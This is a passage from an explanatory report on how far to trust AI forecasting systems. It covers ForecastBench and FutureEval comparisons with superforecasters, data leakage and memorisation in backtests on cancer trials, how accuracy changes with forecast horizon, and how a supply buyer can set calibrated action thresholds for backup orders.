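Different systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome and subtracts the squared gap between the market price and the outcome. If the price is 70%, the forecast is 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price was. The institute then converts the average to a Brier Index. On this scale, always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

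In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people selected for accurate forecasting. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for evidence, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce at least as large a gap in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

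These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a real difference may not show up in a small sample. Half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on only 57 settled market questions. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

#### The age of the human forecasts

The superforecasters' scores come from 39 people in a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its description of the round is accurate. The institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

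The difficulty adjustment partly addresses this objection, because it compares each forecaster with the market on the same questions. It could still mislead, because the market is easier to beat on some questions than on others. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best against the market when the market was least certain. But allowing for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006, compared with their 0.0173 lead over the market.

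Brier Index figures from different dates are harder to compare. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the rescaling, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, including recent ones.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. Metaculus has compared AI systems with current human forecasters in its FutureEval tournaments. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

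For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that they scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

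FutureEval therefore supports the claim of parity, using current forecasts from people who could work together. Individual professionals may still forecast better than the bots, since four of the ten ranked above every bot in the summer.

#### Questions from data series

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, where an AI system can gain an advantage by looking up a lot of data. But by July, Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are data questions too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus adds that half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

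These objections limit where the result applies but don't overturn it. A buyer with years of delivery data is asking something fairly close to a ForecastBench question, unlike a diplomat who wants to know whether two governments will sign an unprecedented treaty.

#### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system could do fairly well just by repeating that price. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better, after a correction for the number of tests.

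ForecastBench's adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the one the 442 were shown (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Dominus describes them as scoring worse than the price they were shown, which slightly understates how hard the test was. Measured against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) did no better than they would have by copying it.

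Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system. The institute had singled it out because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck may explain part of its lead.

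None of this contradicts the finding of parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too, but it matters more for questions that have no market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models, which lack the search tools of the leading systems, with and without the price. Their median index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always guessing 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The buyer's orders have no market price, so a high rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence about how well a system would predict them.

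### Other subjects and kinds of claim

Even excellent forecasters can do badly on some subjects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, whose strongest record is in geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

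Superforecasters are sometimes as accurate as experts even on subjects they don't usually forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament about risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Overall, they were about equally accurate. An average over several subjects can hide a weakness in one of them, so the buyer should score a new subject separately.

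AI forecasters seem to share the weakness in forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander's example is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.

The form of a claim matters as well as its subject. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would affect the chances of another. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The buyer's paired claims about chasing an order are conditional, so they need a separate tally even though they concern the same deliveries.

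Conditional claims can also mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. The buyer tends to chase orders that already look likely to be late, so chased orders can arrive late more often even if chasing helps. The institute tests how well AI systems predict the effects of decisions using *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the difference, which nobody can do with a real delivery.

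The reputation of one AI product may not carry over to another. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, so an ordinary chatbot may not match the systems at the top of ForecastBench.

### Leakage in tests on past events

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so developers often run a backtest, in which they ask a system about past events without telling it what happened. A backtest has leakage if information about the outcome reaches the system anyway. Fezzi's study of cancer trials checked for leakage and found that information had leaked through both the data and the models' memory.

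The data came from a public registry of trials, which replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled when a trial ends. Trials that stop early usually enrol fewer patients, with a median of 96 in the stopped trials and 296 in the completed ones. Sorting the trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment gave a discrimination of 76% without any forecasting. Planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure available when a trial began, had a discrimination of 46%, about the same as guessing.

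To test whether the models remembered the trials, Fezzi removed each trial's title, registry number and enrolment, and asked the models to identify the trial. They gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, depending on the model. Asking whether they recognized a trial was useless, because they claimed to recognize 89% to 99% of the trials.

Fezzi then looked for trials whose outcomes were less likely to be in the models' training data. GPT-5.5's training data ended on 1 December 2025, and the registry first listed 136 other trials as completed or terminated on or after that date. Fezzi gave the models the last version of each entry from before the change, without the enrolment figure. The table shows each forecaster's discrimination, including that of a decision-tree program trained only on older trials, which could not have memorised these.

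| Forecaster | 675 past trials, full entry | 675 past trials, no enrolment figure | 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 84% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 72% | 57% |
| Decision tree | 72% | 56% | 57% |

Without the enrolment figure, the decision tree lost most of its apparent skill, while the language models lost only a little. All four models did much worse on the later trials, and only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than guessing. Someone who relied on the backtest would have greatly overestimated how well the models would do on those trials.

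Lost memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later trials may also have been harder to predict. Memory also doesn't seem to explain why Claude did better than GPT-5.5. Claude's training data ended in June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. It led GPT-5.5 by one point on those trials and by 24 points on the other 43, which were too recent for either model to have seen the outcomes. If Claude's lead came from memory, it should have been larger on the 93 trials. But only nine of the 43 trials had stopped, so the 24-point lead is very uncertain.

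Researchers often sort past cases by date and check whether a model does worse on the newest, but this safeguard would have missed the problem. With the enrolment figure removed, Claude's discrimination was 92% for trials whose results appeared by 2022 and 89% for those whose results appeared from 2025 on. These similar figures do not rule out reliance on memory, because even the newest group of trials had finished collecting their main data before Claude's training ended.

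The buyer could make a similar mistake with old orders. A supplier's current rating may already reflect the late delivery that the system is supposed to predict, so the buyer should rebuild each file as it stood on the day of the claim. A model is unlikely to have memorized a private goods-in log, but it may have memorized public events. To check, the buyer can remove the names and ask the model to identify the case, as Fezzi did.

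Claims logged before the outcome are stronger evidence, because neither the prompt nor the training data can contain a result that does not exist yet. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, says that, for this reason, ForecastBench has no risk of contamination from training data. But the log has to predate the event itself, not just the official record of it. In 27 of Fezzi's 136 later trials, the main data collection had finished before 2024, so some outcomes may have been knowable long before the registry changed.

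### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Large collections of human forecasts give conflicting results on whether forecasts get worse as the horizon gets longer. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency, found that accuracy declined with longer horizons. Muehlhauser reproduces a figure from the project that shows discrimination at different times before a question closed. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days ahead. Both groups were almost always right just before the question closed.

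Prieto, by contrast, found no clear relation between horizon and accuracy in Open Philanthropy's 743 scored predictions. About half of all the predictions the organization's staff had made, including those not yet due, had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more.

Larger collections from two websites gave mixed results. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analyzed about 48,000 snapshots of Metaculus's community forecast and 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, where users write and judge their own questions. Across all forecasts, horizon had almost no correlation with the Brier score. The correlation was 0.02 on Metaculus, where forecasts were slightly worse at longer horizons, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where they were slightly better. When niplav compared whole questions, longer-running ones had slightly better forecasts on PredictionBook,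 with no detectable difference on Metaculus. On the same question, however, later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites.

Prieto suggests that the results differ because of who chose the questions. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered questions set by other people, so the long-range questions were probably about as hard inherently as the short-range ones. PredictionBook's users, like Open Philanthropy's staff, chose their own questions and may have avoided long-range ones that looked hard. Metaculus is in between, because members write most of the questions but anyone can answer them.

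This could hide a real decline. Suppose the buyer asks about established and new suppliers, and the system does worse at twelve months than at one month for each group.

| Suppliers | One-month claims | Brier score | Twelve-month claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 20 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.10 |
| New | 80 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.25 |
| All | 100 | 0.17 | 100 | 0.13 |

The twelve-month claims look better overall because most of them are about established suppliers, which are easier to predict. The buyer can compare horizons fairly by asking about the same suppliers at each one.

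Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem, but later forecasts can score better simply because less of the period remains. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a strike at a supplier this year, and the risk is the same every day until one happens. A forecaster who knows only this has an expected Brier score of 0.24 on 1 January. By 1 December, the forecaster can say 100% if a strike has happened and about 7% if it hasn't. The expected score improves to about 0.03, although the forecaster has learned nothing about what causes strikes. To measure foresight, the buyer should keep the period fixed, for example by comparing forecasts of a strike in December made one month and eleven months ahead.

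There is no reliable estimate of how far ahead people can forecast. When niplav estimated the horizon at which Metaculus forecasts become no better than chance, one curve gave 3.6 years and another gave one day.

Little of the evidence on AI systems is broken down by how far ahead the forecasts look. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted in early 2026 that the questions settled so far were mostly short-range and rich in data. Even the superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024 are less than two and a half years old, and FutureEval's spring questions all settled within about five months. The evidence for parity is therefore much stronger for horizons of weeks or months than for years, and there is none for decades.

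### Using a short-horizon record for a longer claim

A system's short-horizon record gives a rough upper limit on how well it is likely to do on similar claims further ahead. If it can barely tell which orders will be late next month, the buyer has no reason to expect it to do better for orders due in a year. If it does well at one month, the buyer can reasonably try it at twelve, but should not assume that the accuracy or the correction will carry over. The limit does not apply to different kinds of claims. For example, whether a supplier will deliver most of its orders on time over a year can be easier to predict than whether one order will be late next month, because chance delays partly cancel out.

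A system can stay calibrated at long horizons, even with little information, by moving its stated probabilities towards the base rate. The buyer can check for this before any outcomes arrive by asking for the probability of on-time delivery from each of the same 50 suppliers one month and twelve months ahead. If the twelve-month probabilities are as spread out as the one-month ones, the system is probably overconfident at twelve months.

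When there is no record at the longer horizon, the buyer can mix the corrected probability with a base rate for the new kind of claim:

new probability = w × corrected probability + (1 − w) × base rate.

Here w is the buyer's probability that the old record applies. If it does not apply, the formula uses only the base rate, on the assumption that the system's confidence is uninformative. For the factory, the corrected probability is 84%. Suppose that 40% of similar factories have opened within a year of such a promise, and that the buyer sets w at 50%. The new probability is 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 40% = 62%. It would be 73% if w were 75%, and 51% if w were 25%.

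The choice of w is a judgement, and each mismatch in subject, horizon or model version is a reason to lower it. Moving the figure towards 50% instead of towards the base rate would be a mistake for events that rarely happen within the period, such as the institutional plans that Bosse and colleagues asked about. If different comparison groups give different base rates, say 30% for this supplier's past projects and 50% for the whole industry, the buyer should calculate the result for each and keep the range. With an even chance that the record applies, the range is 57% to 67%.

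The buyer can update w as outcomes arrive. Suppose the system has also given 95% to several other factories. Each has an 84% chance of opening on time if the record applies and a 40% chance if it does not. Each factory that opens on time therefore multiplies the odds that the record applies by 84/40, or 2.1, and each late one multiplies them by 16/60, or about 0.27. Starting from even odds, three factories that open on time would raise w to 90%, while two late ones would lower it to about 7%.

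These updates assume that the factories' outcomes are independent, but a shortage of building materials could delay every factory. The true rate may also be neither 84% nor 40%. Once the buyer has a few dozen factory outcomes, fitting a new correction to them is better than using the formula.

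## Setting the level of confidence at which to act

Suppose the system gives 95% confidence that order 119 will arrive on time, and the buyer uses their record to correct this to 84%. Whether 84% is high enough depends on what a late order would cost and what the buyer could do about it. Say a late delivery would stop the production line and cost the company 20,000 dollars. A backup order from a second supplier would prevent that loss but would cost 3,000 dollars whether or not the first order arrives on time.

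If the chance of lateness is p, going without a backup costs 20,000 × p on average, while a backup costs 3,000. The two costs are equal when p is 3,000/20,000, or 15%. This is the buyer's action threshold, and the buyer should order the backup whenever the chance of lateness is above it.

At the stated 95%, the chance of lateness is 5% and the average loss is 1,000 dollars, so the buyer would skip the backup. At the corrected 84%, the chance is 16% and the average loss is 3,200 dollars, so the buyer should order it.

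The same method works when the costs are not in money. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, put the cost of carrying an umbrella on a dry day at 0.1 and the cost of getting caught without one at 0.9. In general, if acting needlessly costs a and failing to act when needed costs b, then

action threshold = a / (a + b).

For the umbrella, the threshold is 10%. For the buyer, a is 3,000 and b is 17,000, because a buyer who had foreseen the delay would still have paid 3,000 for the backup. The buyer's threshold is again 15%.

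The threshold will be wrong if the cost estimates are wrong. If the second supplier also fails one time in five, the backup prevents only 80% of the loss, and the threshold rises to 3,000/16,000, or 18.75%. The buyer should then skip the backup at 84% after all. Mistakes near the threshold cost little, however. With the original costs, the wrong choice at 84% costs only 200 dollars on average, so the buyer need not spend long working out whether the true figure is 84% or 86%.

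Average cost is a sensible guide for a company that places hundreds of orders. A small firm that could go bankrupt after one stoppage should count the harm as more than 20,000 dollars. If it counts the harm as 60,000, its threshold falls to 5%.

### Checking before acting

The buyer often has a third option, to find out more before deciding. Suppose an agent will visit the supplier for 1,000 dollars and learn for certain whether the order will be late, in time for the buyer to order a backup. The buyer always pays for the visit but pays for the backup only if the order will be late, so this option costs 1,000 + 3,000 × p dollars on average.

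Inquiring is cheaper than skipping the backup when 1,000 + 3,000p is less than 20,000p, that is, when p is above 1/17 (5.9%). It is cheaper than ordering the backup immediately when p is below two thirds (66.7%). So the buyer should skip the backup if p is below 5.9%, inquire if it is between 5.9% and 66.7%, and order the backup if it is higher.

| Chance of lateness | Skip | Inquire | Order backup |
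|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (stated 95%, uncorrected) | **1,000** | 1,150 | 3,000 |
| 16% (stated 95%, corrected) | 3,200 | **1,480** | 3,000 |
| 27% (stated 80%, corrected) | 5,400 | **1,810** | 3,000 |
| 42% (stated 60%, corrected) | 8,400 | **2,260** | 3,000 |
| 55% (stated 40%, corrected) | 11,000 | **2,650** | 3,000 |
| 70% | 14,000 | 3,100 | **3,000** |

The figures are average costs in dollars, with the cheapest option in bold. The inquiry also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the correction. The buyer's interval for the 95% claims ran from 75% to 91% on time, or 9% to 25% late. If the buyer can inquire, doing so is the cheapest choice across that whole interval. Otherwise, the cheapest choice changes from skipping the backup to ordering it as the chance of lateness rises.

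The buyer should pay no more for a perfect inquiry than the cost of the cheapest option without it minus the cost if the information were free. This limit is 17,000 × p dollars when p is below the 15% threshold and 3,000 × (1 − p) dollars when p is above it. It peaks at 2,550 dollars when p is 15%, so checking is worth most when the buyer is almost indifferent between acting and not acting.

If the agent has time for only a few visits, it should start with the orders that have a stated confidence of 95%, where a visit is worth 2,520 dollars, before those at 40%, where it is worth 1,350. The buyer would otherwise order a backup for all of them, so a visit saves money only when it shows that the backup is unnecessary.

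In practice, an inquiry will miss some late orders. If the agent detects only 80% of them, the inquiry costs 1,000 + 6,400 × p, and it is the best option only when the chance of lateness is between 7.4% and 31.3%. At a 16% chance, an inquiry that detects fewer than about 44% of late orders is worse than ordering the backup without inquiring.

The table also shows that the system is less useful to this buyer than it seems. Once the buyer corrects the stated figures, inquiring is best at all four levels in the record, so the buyer could ignore the system, inquire about every order and pay the same 2,050 dollars on average. A buyer who took the stated figures at face value would skip the backup at 95% and pay 2,480 dollars on average. The correction therefore saves 430 dollars an order only for a buyer who would otherwise have trusted those figures. To do better than inquiring every time, the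 buyer needs a way to pick out orders whose chance of being late is below 5.9% or above 66.7%.

### Why a calibrated probability is enough for a user who knows nothing else

A user who knows only the forecast can do no better than to treat a calibrated probability as true, whatever the costs. The proof is short. Take all the orders to which a calibrated system gives the same chance v of being late. A buyer who sees only that figure can't tell these orders apart, so the buyer has no basis for treating some differently from others. Suppose an action costs L if the order is late and T if it is on time. Because the system is calibrated, a share v of the orders will be late, and the average cost of taking that action on all of them is

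v × L + (1 − v) × T.

This is what the buyer would calculate by taking v at face value, so the action that looks cheapest is the cheapest on average. The same is true for every other value of v, so no other rule based only on the forecasts can have a lower total cost. Choosing at random between actions does not help, because it only averages their costs.

L and T can be anything, so the same forecasts work for a buyer with a threshold of 15% and a colleague with a threshold of 40%. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a system must be calibrated if taking its forecasts at face value is best for every possible decision. Their proof uses a decision whose loss is the squared gap in the Brier score. The extra loss from taking the forecasts at face value then equals the calibration error part of the score, which is zero only for a calibrated system.

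If the system is not calibrated, the best rule is to correct its figures with a lookup table and then act on the result. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which a stated 40% should be corrected to 20% and a stated 60% to 80%. A user with a threshold of 30% would act on the stated 40% but should not.

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the two benefits of calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that users pay on average what they expected. No regrets means that no other rule for turning forecasts into actions would have cost them less. The buyer who trusts the stated 95% gets neither benefit. They expect to lose 1,000 dollars an order but lose 3,200, which is 1,720 more than an inquiry would have cost.

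All of this assumes that users want the lowest average cost. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost all research on calibration and decisions assumes this. The small firm that counts a stoppage as 60,000 dollars can still use the results, because that figure already reflects its fear of ruin.

### How much miscalibration can cost

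Hu and Wu proposed a measure called calibration decision loss, the most that any user could gain on average by correcting the forecasts before acting. It covers every decision in which the best and worst results differ by no more than a fixed amount. As a fraction of that amount, the loss is at most twice the average calibration error. The buyer's average calibration error is 6.25 points and the costs differ by at most 20,000 dollars, so using the uncorrected figures can't cost the buyer more than an average of 2,500 dollars an order. The actual loss was 430 dollars, or 50 if no inquiry was available.

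The loss can be much smaller than the limit because an error matters only if it changes the action. Gopalan and Hu give two examples that show the extremes, and both work with an error of five points:

- A system always says 50% about events that happen 55% of the time. Someone who has to bet on yes or no, and picks no at 50%, wins 45% of the bets when they could have won 55%. They lose 10% of the amount at stake.
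- A system's forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is five points too high. No user can lose more than about 0.3% of the amount at stake, because few of the forecasts are close enough to any one threshold for five points to matter.

A user with limited time should therefore check calibration near the action threshold first. The buyer has little reason to care whether a stated 40% means 45% or 50%.

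Checking the system's confidence near the threshold may also require fewer claims. Kiyani and colleagues study a cautious user who knows only that some averages are correct and wants the best worst-case result consistent with them. Trusting the forecasts is the best rule for this user if they are right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. A buyer who only decides whether to use a backup then has two averages to check. For orders above 85%, the system stated 95% and 84% arrived on time. For the rest, it stated 60% on average and 58.7% arrived on time. Nearly all of the overconfidence is therefore in the orders for which the buyer would skip the backup.

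One correction can also serve many users. Gopalan and colleagues show that no fixed number of claims is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss reliably if the correction can take any form. Reliable estimation becomes feasible if the correction never gives a higher stated figure a lower corrected one. Isotonic regression makes corrections of this kind and, given enough data, does nearly as well as the best of them for every set of costs at once. The buyer could correct the system's figures once and share the corrected figures with colleagues whose thresholds differ.

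Developers can build a similar guarantee into a system that makes one forecast after another. The usual target is low swap regret, meaning that users would have gained little by consistently replacing one action with another, such as ordering a backup every time they had chosen not to. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) gives a method for yes-or-no forecasts in which the total swap regret of every user who acts on them grows roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts. Average regret per forecast therefore roughly halves when the number of forecasts quadruples.

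### When the user knows more than the system

The proof relied on the buyer being unable to tell the orders apart. Suppose instead that the buyer knows which orders come from familiar suppliers and which come from new ones. Of the orders with a stated confidence of 95%, two thirds come from familiar suppliers, and 96% of those arrive on time. The other third come from new suppliers, and only 60% of those arrive on time. The average is still 84%, so the corrected figure is calibrated, but it is too low for familiar suppliers and too high for new ones.

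| Orders at a stated 95% | On time | Skip | Inquire | Order backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 3,200 | **1,480** | 3,000 |
| Familiar suppliers | 96% | **800** | 1,120 | 3,000 |
| New suppliers | 60% | 8,000 | **2,200** | 3,000 |

The buyer should skip the backup for familiar suppliers and inquire about new ones. This costs an average of $1,267 an order, $213 less than inquiring about every supplier. If the buyer can't inquire, they should order backups only for new suppliers. That costs an average of $1,533 an order, just over half the $3,000 it would cost to order a backup every time.

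Splitting the record makes each estimate less certain. Of 100 claims at 95%, about 67 would be for familiar suppliers. With three of those orders late, the interval for the chance of lateness runs from about 1% to 12.5%. That includes the 5.9% at which an inquiry becomes worthwhile, so the buyer can't yet be sure that skipping it is right. The case for inquiring about new suppliers is much stronger. With 13 of 33 orders late, the interval runs from about 23% to 58%, well above 5.9%.

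Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a person who, like the buyer, has knowledge of their own. This person has their own confidence in an outcome and also sees a calibrated figure from an AI system. They assume that a rational person never relies less on an outcome when either confidence is higher. They prove that in some situations no rule that meets this condition is the best one, even if the system is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a reliable guide.

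An invented set of 200 orders shows how this can happen:

| System's confidence | Supplier | Orders | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Familiar | 80 | 80 (100%) |
| 90% | New | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 70% | Familiar | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| 70% | New | 80 | 56 (70%) |

The system is calibrated, since 90 of the 100 orders given 90% confidence arrived on time, as did 70 of the 100 given 70%. The buyer is right to trust familiar suppliers more, because 94% of their orders were on time, against 66% for new suppliers. But among new suppliers, the orders with higher confidence were on time less often. This could happen if the system's 90% is based on promised delivery dates and unreliable new suppliers make the most optimistic promises.

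Suppose a backup now costs 7,000 dollars, which makes the threshold a 35% chance of lateness. The best rule is to order a backup only when the supplier is new and the system's stated confidence is 90%, which costs an average of 3,700 dollars an order. A buyer who assumes that higher stated confidence always makes an order more reliable would never find that rule, and could do no better than an average of 4,000 dollars.

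Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to remedy this by aligning the system's confidence with the user's own. Confidence is aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls when both the system's figure and the user's confidence stay the same or rise. Calibrating the system separately at each level of the user's confidence is enough to align it. For the invented orders, the corrected figures would be 100% for one kind of supplier and 50% for the other where the system said 90%, and 70% for both where it said 70%. A buyer could then apply the 35% threshold directly.

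*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment which suggests that alignment helps, though perhaps not by much. In the experiment, 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Each saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw a calibrated probability from an AI system, and could then change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw.

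People who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. But the groups saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fairer comparison kept the bias in the cards the same and recalibrated the system for each level of the participants' confidence. Recalibration improved final guesses by only about two points.

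Alignment also makes a good rule easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that if confidence is perfectly aligned, the best rule is a single cut-off on the system's confidence for each level of the user's own. With four levels of the user's confidence and ten of the system's, the user has four cut-offs to learn instead of 40 choices. The threshold in actual probability does not change. For the buyer it is always a 15% chance of lateness, but when the system states 95% confidence, the actual chance of lateness is below 15% for familiar suppliers and far above it for new ones.

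The researchers tested this by replaying data from two earlier experiments through several learning programs. In seven of eight settings, programs that looked for cut-offs made better choices than one that learned each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was a task that involved guessing from census data whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In that task, the chance that the answer was yes did not rise steadily with the system's confidence. These results come from computer programs, and people may learn more slowly. The programs also saw every outcome whatever they chose, while the buyer does so only if the original order stays in place when the backup is ordered.

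A company might prefer to automate the choice of which orders go to the system and which go to the buyer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the program making this choice needs calibration fine enough to distinguish the cases where the buyer does better from those where the system does. It can't fully achieve this if the buyer relies on information the program doesn't have, such as a phone call about a lorry driver who has just resigned. If the buyer can record this knowledge in the log, even as a column marked "familiar" or "new", the correction can use it. Otherwise the buyer should keep the final decision.

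### When a less accurate system is more useful

A user who can fall back on their own judgement should choose a system by how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as by its accuracy. Suppose a person answers 55% of questions correctly. One AI system is right 66% of the time, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so the person does best by always accepting its answer. Another is right 55% of the time, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The person can accept the 55% that are right and answer the rest alone. If their errors are unrelated to the system's, they will be right on 55% + 45% × 55%, or about 80%, of the questions.

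Li and Steyvers (2025) derived a formula for the cases in between in *Beyond Accuracy*. It gives the joint accuracy of a person and an AI system from the person's confidence and the system's accuracy and discrimination. It assumes that the person knows how often the system is right at each confidence level. They then tested the idea on 110 people, who judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation, saw a system's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. The table compares the formula's results for a person who is always 55% sure with the participants' results.

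| System's accuracy | System's discrimination | Joint accuracy from the formula | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 77% | 78% |

People with the less accurate system in the last row did better than those with the more accurate systems in the first three rows, and as well as those with the system in the fourth. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the differences from the first three groups were statistically significant. The effect would probably be smaller with most real systems, because their discrimination is below 99%.

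The advantage disappears if the person has nothing useful to add. Someone who knows nothing about the question should always accept the system's answer, so only the system's accuracy matters. Discrimination matters a great deal to a buyer who can phone the supplier or send an agent, because it determines how well the buyer can identify the orders worth checking.

Calibration alone is also a poor basis for choosing a system. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a miscalibrated forecaster that is at least as useful for every decision as a perfectly calibrated one. For example, people do at least as well with a forecaster who says 95% before every rainy day and 5% before every dry one as with a calibrated forecaster who says 30% every day, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

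### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Some organisations can't say how bad each kind of mistake is but can say how many mistakes they will tolerate, and they can set the threshold from that error budget. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tested this on the records of intensive-care patients in the United States. They used conventional prediction models, such as logistic regression, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital and whether they would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours. They wanted to know which of these predictions a hospital could use without a clinician reviewing them.

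The method tries 26 confidence thresholds, from 50% to 100%, on a sample of patients with known outcomes. A threshold passes if the error rate among predictions above it could not plausibly exceed the budget. The hospital uses the lowest threshold that passes, or reviews every prediction if none does. The tests are strict enough that, at least 95% of the time, the chosen threshold keeps the long-run error rate within the budget.

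For deaths, with a budget of 10%, the thresholds let through 86% to 97% of predictions, depending on the model and the hospitals. For long stays, the main model did much worse:

| Error budget | Long-stay predictions used without review, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | Almost none |
| 15% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 15% |

Even with an error limit of 20%, no threshold passed in about half of the 1,000 random splits of the data. A simpler rule with no guarantee would have let through 77% of the predictions, and 18% of those were wrong. This error rate was below the limit, but samples of 500 patients were often too small to establish that with the required certainty. Larger samples would allow more predictions through.

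The result for deaths is less impressive than it looks because only 9% to 11% of the patients died. Predicting survival every time would have given an error rate close to 10% without any model. An error budget also treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed death far worse needs separate budgets for the two errors, or a threshold based on how bad each error is, like the buyer's.

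Confidence was still useful for deciding which long-stay predictions to review. The model made 222 errors in 1,000 predictions. If clinicians reviewed the 235 least confident predictions and corrected 80% of the errors among them, about 156 errors would remain, compared with 180 if they reviewed 235 predictions at random. Yu and colleagues had hoped to improve the selection by adding scores for the quality of the model's explanations and their agreement with medical guidelines, but this changed fewer than 1% of the decisions.

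The buyer could use the same approach to decide when to skip the backup. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 15% of orders at a given level of stated confidence are late, the buyer would need no more than eight late orders out of 100. At a stated confidence of 95%, 16 were late, so that level fails the test. The guarantee would hold only if new orders came from the same mix as the old ones, so a buyer who starts using more new suppliers would have to set the threshold again.

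## Responding when the system is confident

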